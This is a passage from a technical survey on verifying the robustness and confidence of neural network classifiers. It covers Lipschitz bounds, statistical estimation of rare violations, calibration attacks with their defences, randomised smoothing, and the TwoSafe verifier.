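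The disadvantage is that solving the problem becomes very slow as the network grows, because one matrix has to describe every neuron. Using a single factor for each layer is faster but gives looser bounds. Another option is to split the network into parts, bound each separately and multiply the results, but this loses some information about how the parts interact.

Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, replace the large matrix condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones. They can do this without losing accuracy because only neighbouring layers connect directly. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than multiplying the layers' constants.

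### Using the chosen region to tighten the bound

LipSDP allows every relu to have any slope from 0 to 1, because over the whole input space it may be on or off. Near a given image, many relus cannot switch. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses this to prove bounds for a chosen L2 neighbourhood.

Their algorithm works through the network one layer at a time. For each neuron, it calculates the neuron's input at the centre of the neighbourhood and an upper bound on how fast that input can change. The neuron's possible inputs lie within the centre value plus or minus this bound times the radius. A relu's slope is 0 if this whole range is negative and 1 if it is all positive. Only relus whose range includes zero keep the full range of slopes. The algorithm similarly narrows the range of slopes for smooth functions such as tanh.

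At the point (0.3, 0.7), the second relu in the brightness network, whose inputs are x₁ and x₂, receives x₁ − x₂ = −0.4. Within an L2 radius of 0.1, this value can change by at most √2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.141, so the relu stays off. The network then reduces to x₁ + x₂, and its local constant L is √2, about 1.41, instead of 2. Once the radius exceeds 0.283, the second relu can switch on, and L rises to 2.

After each layer, the algorithm summarises its results so far in one matrix and passes that to the next layer. It therefore solves a series of small problems, and the total time grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Xu and Sivaranjani offer three versions. "Acc" chooses a separate factor for each neuron, "Fast" chooses one per layer, and "CF" uses a formula that needs no solver.

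They compared these with other methods on randomly generated networks with five inputs and two outputs, using a neighbourhood of radius 1. ECLipsE, their earlier method, also works layer by layer but covers the whole input space.

| Method | Region covered | Bound on L, 25 layers of 40 neurons | Time for that network | Bound on L, 40 layers of 100 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of layer constants | all inputs | 24,404 | not reported | 558 million |
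| LipSDP, factor per neuron | all inputs | 2.11 | 98 s | 443 |
| LipSDP, factor per layer | all inputs | 9.57 | 59 s | 3,003 |
| ECLipsE | all inputs | 8.98 | 29 s | 844 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | all inputs | 75.1 | 0.04 s | 33,545 |
| Local, Acc | radius 1 | 1.32 | 44 s | 0.00005 |
| Local, Fast | radius 1 | 10.1 | 23 s | 467 |
| Local, CF | radius 1 | 62.4 | 0.3 s | 28,903 |

Xu and Sivaranjani had to split LipSDP's problem for the larger network into parts of ten layers. Acc's bound of 0.00005 means the network's output is almost constant within the neighbourhood, which can't be learned from a bound for all inputs.

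The local method, Acc, can give a looser bound than LipSDP, whose bound holds for every input. For a network with 15 layers of 10 neurons, Acc gave a bound of 35.0 and LipSDP gave 8.3. Acc fixes each layer's factors before it reaches the later layers, whereas LipSDP chooses them all together. Both bounds are valid, so a developer with the resources to run both methods can use the smaller one.

A local bound helps more as the neighbourhood shrinks. Xu and Sivaranjani tested radii from 5 down to 1/3,125 on a network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. The product of layer constants was about 31 billion at every radius, while the slope at the centre was 0.0015. Acc's bound fell sharply at a radius of 1/25 and Fast's at 1/125, and both came close to the slope at the centre as the radius shrank further. L can never be smaller than that slope, so the bounds were then almost exact.

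This happens because no neuron can switch within a small enough neighbourhood, so the slope is the same throughout. At larger radii, the algorithm has to allow for more possible switches, so the bound loosens. A nearly exact bound at radius 1/125 is therefore little help if the perturbations that matter are much larger.

Xu and Sivaranjani also tested two small digit classifiers, both at least 98% accurate. They trained one in the usual way and the other with a penalty on steep slopes. At every radius from 1/256 to 1/2, the one trained with the penalty had lower average bounds on L and changed its label less often under attack. Its local bounds guaranteed the label within a radius that was, on average, 6.14 times the radius guaranteed by the product of layer constants.

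A local L is a valid bound only inside the neighbourhood for which the algorithm proved it, so the guaranteed radius can't exceed that neighbourhood's radius. A larger neighbourhood raises this cap but usually also raises L, so a developer may need to try several sizes.

ECLipsE-Gen-Local computes a limit that is guaranteed to hold throughout a neighbourhood, whereas CLEVER only estimates one. But Xu and Sivaranjani tested ECLipsE-Gen-Local only on fully connected networks with at most 784 inputs, and they leave convolutional and residual networks to future work. CLEVER can already handle large ImageNet classifiers of those types.

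### How often a change exceeds a limit

If inputs vary by chance, a developer may accept an excessive change in the output that happens once in a billion cases. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) therefore estimates the probability that a random perturbation breaks a stated limit. The limit can apply to the label or any other property of the output, such as requiring that a score change by at most β.

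Random sampling works poorly when violations are rare. If a violation has probability p, the chance that n independent samples include no violations is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10⁻⁸, a million samples include none 99% of the time. Estimating p to within about 10% takes about 10 billion samples, because it requires around a hundred violations.

Multi-level splitting breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester starts with 10,000 random perturbations and measures how close each comes to breaking the limit. The closest 1,000 set the first level. The tester copies these until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that falls back below the level. The closest tenth of the new 10,000 set the next level, and the process repeats until the level reaches the limit.

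The probability of reaching each level from the one before is one in ten. If the perturbations reach the limit after eight levels, the estimated probability is 0.1⁸, or 10⁻⁸. With 1,000 steps per copy at each level, this takes about 80 million runs of the network. Under ideal conditions, that is less than 1% of the runs plain sampling needs for similar accuracy. In practice, the copies are not fully independent, which can bias the estimate, but taking more steps reduces this problem.

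Webb and colleagues checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and that the other 328 always held. Plain sampling with 10 billion samples per property found no violation for eight of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172 and none for the other 328. A typical run of splitting took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

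The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, whereas plain sampling took about an hour and could measure only the more common violations. Where both methods worked, their results agreed.

If no violation exists, the levels never reach the limit, so the algorithm needs a stopping rule. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues stopped once the estimated probability fell below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and treated it as zero. This is strong evidence that random noise would very rarely cause a violation, but it does not prove that no violation exists. If the algorithm finds a violation, the perturbed input proves that one exists.

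That experiment compared splitting with formal certificates on a digit classifier during training for stability. The certificate computations ran out of memory at L∞ radii of 0.2 and 0.3, and even at 0.1 during the first part of training. Splitting gave estimates throughout, which showed that training for a radius of 0.1 also improved stability at 0.2, but that stability at 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds.

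Webb and colleagues warn that their measure may not suit cases where someone chooses the perturbation deliberately. It could be very misleading for the brightness classifier, where an attacker limited to an L∞ radius of 0.3 can change the label of the example image by darkening the left half by slightly more than 0.2. If each pixel instead varies independently and at random within that radius, the probability of a label change is below 10⁻¹³⁵, which splitting with the stopping rule above would report as zero.

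### From one image to the whole domain

A tester can infer little about other images from the probability for one image. To get a global estimate, the tester can draw both the image and the perturbation at random, or draw random pairs of nearby inputs. The 2019 paper *Robustness of Neural Networks*, described in the background section, uses random pairs.

If n independent random pairs include no violation of the limit, the true probability of a violation is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Three million pairs without a violation therefore put that probability below about one in a million. If some pairs do violate the limit, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference between the measured and true shares of violations. For 1,000 pairs, that difference is at most 4.3 percentage points, again with 95% confidence.

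Measuring each image more precisely does not reduce the uncertainty about images outside the sample. Suppose a tester runs multi-level splitting on 1,000 images and estimates that the probability of a violation is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁹ for each. Even if every estimate is right, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of images in the domain have a higher probability. Improving this figure would require testing more images.

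A global average also doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few images. An average violation probability of 1% could mean that every image fails for 1% of perturbations, or that one image in a hundred always fails. Reporting each image's result alongside the average would distinguish these cases. The guarantee also depends on drawing test images from the same population as the images the network will process in use. If a tester samples only daytime photographs, the guarantee does not cover photographs taken at night. A two-copy proof avoids this problem if its limit is tight enough to use.

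## Confidence that moves while the label stays

People often use a classifier's confidence to decide what to do with its answer. A clinic might accept an X-ray label with 95% confidence but send one with 60% confidence to a radiologist. A perturbation that changes the confidence but not the label can therefore send the wrong cases to the radiologist, and a test that compares only labels will not detect the change.

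### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the images it labels with 80% confidence, it should get 80% right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. To compute it, testers group predictions into bins by confidence and average the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of images.

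Suppose a model labels 80 images with 95% confidence and is right on 90% of them, and labels another 20 with 60% confidence and is right on 70%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 points.

Good calibration does not guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that is right 76% of the time and reports 76% confidence for every image has no calibration error, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. To measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, a tester accepts only the most confident predictions and records the error rate among them, then repeats this for every possible share of accepted images. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower values are better.

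### Reversing the order of right and wrong answers

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack called ACE that lowers a model's confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. ACE shifts every pixel by ε, using the gradient of the confidence to choose the direction. If the predicted label changes, ACE halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, ACE leaves the image unaltered.

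ACE was tested on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives the AURC when the attacker has full access to the network.

| Network | Accuracy at every radius | No attack | L∞ radius 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Ten ResNet-50s, averaged | 77.8% | 6.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 51.1% |
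| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.7% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 29.2% | 55.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0, adversarially trained | 76.6% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 57.0% |

For ResNet-50, ranking the images at random would give an AURC of 24.0%, the network's overall error rate. Ranking every wrong answer ahead of every right one would give the worst possible AURC, 58.2%, and the attack came close to that at radius 0.005. If a user had accepted only the 20% of EfficientNet's answers with the highest confidence, almost all of them would have been wrong. In one example, the network became more confident in labeling a pair of binoculars a tank than in labeling a real tank correctly.

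Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, halved the AURC at radius 0.0005 but did not help at 0.005. Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that it gives no significant protection, which seems too harsh given the result at the smaller radius. Averaging ten networks had a similar effect.

Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving an attacked image would erase changes at the smallest radii, such as 0.0005. An attacker would have to feed the altered numbers directly into the network. The attacker would also need to know which of the network's answers are right, although another accurate classifier could provide a good guess. ACE does not require the network's weights. Perturbations calculated on ten other ResNet-50s, with a radius of 0.05, raised ResNet-50's AURC to 45.7%.

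### Pushing confidence up, down or to a random level

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) measured calibration instead of ranking. Their attacks try random square-shaped changes to an image and keep those that move the confidence in the desired direction without changing the label. The attacker sees only the network's outputs. The researchers tested 500 images from each dataset, using an L∞ radius of 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 photographs (88.1% accuracy) and German traffic signs (97.2%).

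| Attack | Photographs: mean confidence | Photographs: calibration error | Signs: mean confidence | Signs: calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.6% | 5.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Lower confidence | 46.5% | 54.0% | 59.1% | 39.6% |
| Raise confidence | 99.6% | 12.4% | 99.8% | 2.9% |
| Lower it if right, raise it if wrong | 50.2% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 41.9% |
| Move it towards a random level | 51.4% | 55.8% | 59.9% | 39.9% |

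Raising confidence did little harm because these networks were already confident and usually right. It improved the calibration of a vision transformer on the photographs, cutting its calibration error from 6.4% to 4.3%, because that network had been underconfident, with 93.5% accuracy but 88.2% mean confidence. A large confidence shift therefore does not always produce a large calibration error, so a tester should report both.

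Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. For photographs that ResNet-50 labelled with about 90% confidence, the attack needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by 10 points and 36.5 to raise it by about as much. The shape of the softmax function probably explains much of this difference. With two classes, the gap between their scores has to shrink by only 0.81 for confidence to fall from 90% to 80%, but has to grow by 2.40 for it to rise from 90% to 99%.

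The attacks were also hard to detect. One detector separated ordinary adversarial photographs from clean ones perfectly. It scored 70.5% for attacks that lowered confidence and 52.3% for attacks that raised it, where guessing would score 50%.

### Why a stability test passes these networks

These attacks change a network's confidence but discard any perturbation that changes the predicted label. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and neither monitoring it nor comparing labels in a stability test will detect the attack.

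Even when labels are provably stable, small input changes can make a classifier more confident in a wrong answer than in a correct one. Suppose the two-input classifier with score gap z = 2x₁ − x₂ labels (1, 0) correctly with 88.1% confidence and (0.5, 0) wrongly with 73.1%. Within L∞ radius 0.2, z can move by 0.6, so the correct answer's confidence can fall to 80.2% while the wrong answer's rises to 83.2%. Both labels are provably stable at this radius, since they cannot flip below radii of 0.667 and 0.333 respectively. The confidence order can reverse at any radius above 0.167, because the two scores only have to pass each other, not reach the decision boundary.

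ResNet-50's results under ACE fit this explanation at the smaller radii. At a radius of 0.0005, the average step was 0.00042, so at least two thirds of the images kept their label at the full step. At 0.005, the average step was 0.0022, so many images had a label-changing perturbation within the full radius. A worst-case stability test at 0.005 would have found those perturbations, but a test of the attacked images would not.

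A sensitivity criterion for confidence closes this gap. If no confidence can shift by more than β, two predictions whose confidences differ by more than 2β keep their order. With β = 0.05, a prediction with 95% confidence stays ahead of one with 80%.

### Defences without a guarantee

The most common way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one number chosen on held-out data. It does almost nothing against these attacks. Obadinma and colleagues applied their most harmful attack, which lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, to ResNet-50 with several defences. On the photographs, the results were:

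| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error before attack | After attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 3.4% | 64.3% |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 4.8% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 3.5% | 43.1% |
| AAA | 88.0% | 3.8% | 22.5% |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 5.1% | 21.8% |

AAA adjusts the network's outputs to hinder attackers who rely on querying it, so it may offer less protection against someone who has the weights. Compression scaling, which the group proposed, maps low confidences to a higher and narrower range. It works because most answers are right, so most low confidences under attack are misleading. But it also raises the confidence of images that the network was rightly unsure about. Since it seems to keep the images in the same order of confidence, it probably could not correct a ranking that an attack had reversed.

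Adversarial training can damage calibration. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a calibration error of 20.7% before any attack. The ordinary network's error was 3.1%, and it rose only to 18.8% under their worst attack at radius 8/255. Adversarial training did better on ImageNet, where an attack of radius 2/255 raised an ordinary ResNet-50's error from 3.7% to 47.2%, but raised the adversarially trained version's error only from 9.0% to 13.5%.

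### How averaging over noise limits confidence

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds for every attack within a stated L2 radius. It adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times and combines the network's answers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved on earlier versions by proving the largest radius within which the method can guarantee the label. In this version, the network's label for each noisy copy counts as one vote, whether its confidence is 51% or 99%, so the guaranteed radius contains little information about confidence.

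Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, confirmed this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the label radius barely tracked the network's confidence. Many ImageNet photographs had a large radius and low confidence. They therefore average the confidences instead of counting votes. If the average for a class is p at image x, then at any x′ within L2 distance ε it is at least

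Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Replacing the minus sign before ε/σ with a plus gives the upper limit.

The bound holds because the noisy copies of x and x′ largely overlap when ε is small compared with σ. The average confidence over these copies falls fastest when the network has 100% confidence on one side of a flat boundary and 0% on the other. If the average at x is 90%, that boundary is 1.28σ away. An input moved σ towards the boundary is still 0.28σ from it, and 61% of its noisy copies fall on the confident side. An average confidence of 90% therefore cannot drop below 61% or rise above 99% within a distance σ of x.

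Real networks are rarely so extreme, and Kumar and colleagues get a tighter limit by using the whole spread of confidences. Suppose 80% of the noisy copies give 95% confidence and the rest give 70%, so the average is still 90%. Every copy gives at least 70%, and moving the image cannot bring the average below that. The share of copies with the extra 25 points can fall from 80% to 44%, so the new lower limit is 70 + 0.44 × 25, or about 81%.

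Sampling error weakens both limits. With the experiments' settings of 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% statistical confidence, the two limits in this example become about 60% and 76%. The tighter method also certified clearly more images at a given radius in those experiments.

The main drawback is that certifying one image requires running the network 100,000 times, which would take 100 seconds for a network that processes 1,000 images a second. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) gives a similar sample count for certifying a label radius of 4σ, and examines attacks on the random-number generator that produces the noise. The guarantee covers only the averaged classifier, not the original network, and only perturbations within the stated L2 radius. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

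The proof limits how far the averaged classifier's confidence can move when the input changes, but a certified confidence can still be wrong. For example, the classifier might give 90% confidence to answers that are right only half the time.

### From one prediction to calibration

Emde and colleagues combine the limits for individual images into a limit for a whole set. They start with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the labels cannot change, the score is worst when every right answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer has its highest.

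Ten predictions at 90% confidence, nine of them right, have a Brier score of 0.09. If each confidence can range from 61% to 99%, the score can worsen to as much as 0.23. On real images, the certified Brier score roughly doubled at radius 0.25 for classifiers smoothed with little noise, and rose by less than half for those smoothed with more. However, more noise gave worse scores at small radii.

The calibration error is harder to bound because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. In the example it starts at zero, since 90% confidence matches 90% accuracy. If an attacker moves the confidence of the nine right answers to 61% and that of the wrong one to 99%, they fall into different bins and the error rises to 45%. With thousands of images, finding the worst arrangement means choosing both a confidence and a bin for each. The group uses a numerical solver that finishes within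 minutes but may miss the worst case, so they call the result approximate. A simpler search found errors up to about 20 points lower, so a weak search can greatly understate the danger.

They also fine-tuned adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on perturbations that the same kind of solver chose to harm calibration. The table compares the best approximate worst-case errors among classifiers whose certified accuracy was within three points of the highest. Certified accuracy is the share of images guaranteed to be classified correctly at that radius.

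| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Worst-case calibration error, adversarial training | After calibration training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

Each training step took only about 3% longer than ordinary adversarial training for smoothed classifiers, which already takes a lot of computation. The training reduced the possible calibration error at the larger radii, but an error of 47% would still make the confidence nearly useless. On ImageNet the improvement was only 1–2%. The calculation leaves out images whose label has no guarantee at the chosen radius, so the errors at radius 1.00 describe a smaller and easier set of images than those at 0.05.

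### Low entropy and dropout variance as signs of robustness

Certificates are expensive, so a cheap indicator would be welcome. The draft of Part 3 of the ISO series suggests two. One, as mentioned earlier, is low entropy. The entropy of the predicted probabilities is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_C ln p_C)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

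Within a single network, lower entropy can go with greater stability. In the two-input example, entropy is lower at (3, 0) than at (1, 0), and the label there is stable over a radius three times as large. But between networks, lower entropy doesn't necessarily mean greater stability. Doubling both scores cuts the entropy at (1, 0) from 0.365 to 0.090 without changing the radius at which the label flips, so any developer could meet an entropy threshold by scaling up a network's scores.

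With three or more classes, a prediction with higher entropy can even have a larger margin, the gap between the top two logits. Probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% have an entropy of 0.67 and a margin of 0.41, while 60%, 20% and 20% have an entropy of 0.95 and a margin of 1.10.

Low entropy can also occur where a network has no basis for an answer. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks almost always become highly confident far from their training data. These networks are piecewise linear, and a straight path away from the origin eventually stays within one piece. The gaps between scores then usually keep growing with distance, and softmax turns them into near-certainty. At (50, 0), ten times beyond the two-input classifier's domain, z is 100 and the entropy is practically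 zero. The label is very stable there, with a radius of 33, but there is no evidence that it is correct.

Pixel values are limited, so images cannot move arbitrarily far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence. Confidence can still be high enough to mislead, so Hein and colleagues propose training the network to give low confidence on inputs far from its data, including at the point near each such input where it is most confident. They report that this greatly reduced the unwanted confidence while test error stayed about the same.

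The draft's other indicator uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons. A tester runs the same image several times with different neurons off. In the draft, low variance between the predictions counts as a sign of robustness, but this variance measures sensitivity to changes in the network, not in the input.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested both indicators under attack, using MobileNetV2 on ImageNet. They ranked predictions first by the entropy of the class probabilities averaged over 30 dropout runs, then by the variance of the probabilities over 10 runs. At radius 0.005, the AURC rose from 9.5% to 62.3% for entropy and from 12.0% to 62.4% for variance. Random ranking would give about 28%, so the predictions with the lowest entropy or variance were mostly wrong. At radius 0.05, the AURC for variance was only 44.5%. The larger neighbourhood contains every perturbation in the smaller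 one, so its true worst case must be at least as bad, and the lower figure reflects a weakness of ACE's single large step.

Measuring entropy before and after a perturbation is more useful than measuring it once, because the difference is a form of sensitivity. This difference can also reveal changes that the confidence shift misses, such as when class probabilities move from 60%, 40% and 0% to 60%, 20% and 20%. Like the confidence shift, it can be zero even when the label flips, so testers also need to record labels.

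A fall in entropy is harmless or even welcome when the label is right, but dangerous when it is wrong. ACE raises entropy for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, so the average change over all images could be near zero even as the ranking collapses. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this problem but requires correct labels for the test images.

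## Proofs about confident predictions

No useful classifier can give the same label to every two inputs within ε of each other, because some of these pairs lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. On a continuous domain, this is true however small ε is. If a straight line from a "cat" input to a "dog" input is divided into steps shorter than ε, the label must change between the start and end of at least one step.

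*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that robustness cannot be certified under one published definition of certification. Other researchers have relaxed the requirement near decision boundaries. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) let the classifier decline to answer. Two inputs within ε of each other must have the same label unless the classifier abstains on at least one.

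Leino and colleagues' networks abstain when the margin is too small for a Lipschitz bound to guarantee the label. For the two-input classifier with scores 2x₁ and x₂ and an L∞ radius of 0.25, they abstain when the margin is 0.375 or less. Two points that receive different labels must then have score gaps that differ by more than 0.75, which is impossible within that radius. On handwritten digits, they trained a network that classified 63% of the test images correctly with a guarantee for every L2 change up to 1.58.

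### Asymmetric and symmetric versions

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the network's own confidence to decide which inputs count. For all inputs x and y in the domain, they require

class(x) = class(y) whenever ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ

where τ is a chosen confidence threshold. Labels may still change at a boundary, but every input with confidence above τ must have the same label as all its neighbours within ε.

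In June 2026, Athavale and colleagues proposed a weaker version that adds the condition conf(y) > τ, so labels have to agree only when both predictions are confident. They call the 2024 version asymmetric and the new one symmetric.

Their example is a classifier with a single input x and two scores, x and 0. Its decision boundary is at 0, and its confidence reaches 75% at a distance of ln 3, or about 1.10, on either side. At x = 1.1 it predicts the first class with just over 75% confidence, and at x = −0.4, which is 1.5 away, it predicts the second class with about 60% confidence. With τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, this pair violates the asymmetric version. No pair violates the symmetric version, because inputs with confident predictions of different classes are at least 2.20 apart.

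For the two-input classifier with τ = 0.9, the asymmetric version holds up to an L∞ radius of 0.73 and the symmetric version up to 1.46, again a factor of two.

The case for the symmetric version depends on what happens to uncertain predictions. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence, and altering a few pixels changes the label to "cat" with 60% confidence. If the system sends every prediction below 80% confidence to a person, it never acts on the wrong label. According to the 2026 paper, counting such a pair as a failure is too strict.

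The asymmetric version is the better choice for a system that acts on every label, because a wrong "cat" label does as much harm at 60% confidence as at 95%. The 2024 argument for it was that a confident prediction should be immune to adversarial perturbations. Both versions still allow an attacker to make a confident prediction uncertain, for example by lowering "dog" from 95% to 55%. An attacker could use this to overload the people who review uncertain cases.

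The 2024 definition also covers larger perturbations. To test fairness, Athavale and colleagues compared inputs that differed in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, but were otherwise the same or nearly the same. For a network trained on COMPAS data to predict whether defendants will reoffend, they found a case in which changing the ethnicity changed the label of a prediction made with 96.9% confidence. They proved that no such case exists above 99.9% confidence.

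### Using the margin instead of confidence

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) replaces confidence with the margin, which avoids modeling softmax. Its property is one-sided, like the asymmetric version: if an input's margin is at least δ, no permitted perturbation may change its label. The paper's verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest δ at which the property holds. The perturbation can be an L∞ change or a more visible one, such as a shift in brightness or position.

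In one test, VHAGaR took no more than three hours to calculate exactly how large the margin for a "2" must be to ensure that blackening a 3 by 3 pixel square at the centre of the image can't change the prediction to "3". Sampling gave an estimate only a third as large, so a developer who relied on that estimate would have trusted predictions that the black square could change.

### How TwoSafe represents two nearby inputs

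The 2026 paper also introduces TwoSafe, a verifier that handles much larger networks than its 2024 predecessor. It uses zonotopes, which describe a set of points by a centre and several generators, or directions of movement. Each generator is multiplied by a factor e that can take any value from −1 to 1. For example, an input that ranges from 0 to 1 is written as 0.5 + 0.5e.

Multiplying by weights and adding gives another expression of the same kind, so a zonotope passes through a linear layer without loss of accuracy. A relu that may be on or off needs an approximation. If its input z ranges from −1 to 1, then relu(z) is always within 0.25 of the line 0.5z + 0.25. The verifier replaces the relu with this line and adds a generator of size 0.25 for the error. In the brightness network, with both inputs between 0 and 1, this gives an output range of 0 to 2.5, while the true range is 0 to 2.

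TwoSafe has to describe two inputs that can be anywhere in the domain but never more than ε apart. For a range of 0 to 1 and ε = 0.1, it writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₀ + 0.05e₁

y = 0.5 + 0.45e₀ + 0.05e₂

The shared generator e₀ moves both inputs together through the domain. The separate generators e₁ and e₂ each move one input by up to 0.05, so the inputs differ by at most 0.1. Setting e₀ and e₁ to −1 and e₂ to 1 gives the pair 0 and 0.1.

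Simpler descriptions don't work:

- If the inputs share all their generators, they are always equal, and the verifier would miss every pair that matters.
- If they share none, nothing in the two expressions keeps the inputs close together.
- If y is x plus a separate perturbation of up to 0.1, y can range from −0.1 to 1.1, so the verifier may report failures outside the domain.

Athavale and colleagues proved, with a proof that a computer checked, that their description covers exactly the right pairs.

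### Tracking the difference and checking confidence

TwoSafe calculates a zonotope for each input and a third for the difference between the two inputs, which starts as 0.05e₁ − 0.05e₂. It updates all three at every layer, much like the interleaved copies for regression networks. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) introduced the zonotope version of this technique in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, where they used it to compare two networks on the same input, such as an original network and a smaller version with weights removed.

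Even when both copies of the brightness network receive the same input, each gets its own error generator of size 0.25 at the relu that may switch. Subtracting one copy's result from the other's would therefore leave a possible difference of 0.5, but the tracked difference stays at zero.

The next step turns the confidence threshold into a condition on scores. If one class has a probability above τ, every other class has less than 1 − τ. The top score must then lead every other by more than

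ln(τ / (1 − τ))

which is 0.41 for τ = 0.6, 2.20 for τ = 0.9 and 4.60 for τ = 0.99. With more than two classes, a lead of this size does not guarantee the confidence. For example, a lead of 2.20 over each of four other classes gives a confidence of only 69%. TwoSafe therefore checks some pairs that it could have ignored. This keeps its proofs valid but can make a true property harder to prove. The 2024 tool approximated softmax itself, with an error that grew with the number of classes and was already about 17 percentage points for three.

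For every two different classes, TwoSafe solves a linear program (an optimisation problem with only linear conditions) to look for generator values that are consistent with the tracked difference and give one class the required lead for x and the other the required lead for y. In the asymmetric version, the required lead for y is zero. If no such values exist for any two classes, the property holds. If the solver finds some, TwoSafe runs the network on the two corresponding inputs to check whether the violation is real.

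A false alarm means the approximation was too coarse, so TwoSafe splits the problem in two. It does this by splitting a generator, for instance by letting e₀ run from −1 to 0 in one half and from 0 to 1 in the other. The halves then cover inputs from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 1, and this overlap preserves every pair. Cutting the input range at 0.5 would lose pairs such as 0.48 and 0.52. TwoSafe keeps splitting until it has proved every part, found a real violation or run out of time.

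### Results on four networks

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe on four networks. The law-school network predicts whether a student will pass the bar exam. The particle-detector network classifies particles at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The ACAS Xu network advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and the activity network uses data from wearable sensors to recognise movements such as walking.

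| Network | Inputs | Relus | Classes | Width of each input range | Radius 0.001 as a share of the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law school | 4 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.05% |
| Particle detector | 16 | 80 | 5 | 1 | 0.1% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 5 | 0.05 to 1 | 0.1% to 2% |
| Activity | 561 | 500 | 6 | 2 | 0.05% |

Each test had a limit of two hours.

| Network | Radius | τ | Asymmetric version | Symmetric version |
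| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law school | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved in 1.3 s | proved in 2.0 s |
| Law school | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved in 1.5 s | proved in 2.0 s |
| Particle detector | 0.001 | 0.6 and 0.7 | timed out | timed out |
| Particle detector | 0.001 | 0.8 | timed out | proved in 58 s |
| Particle detector | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved in 0.7 s | proved in 38 s |
| Particle detector | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved in 2.4 s | proved in 5.4 s |
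| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timed out | proved in 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved in 6,742 s | proved in 6,355 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved in 182 s | proved in 146 s |
| Activity | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved in 1.4 s | proved in 11 s |
| Activity | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample in 11 s |
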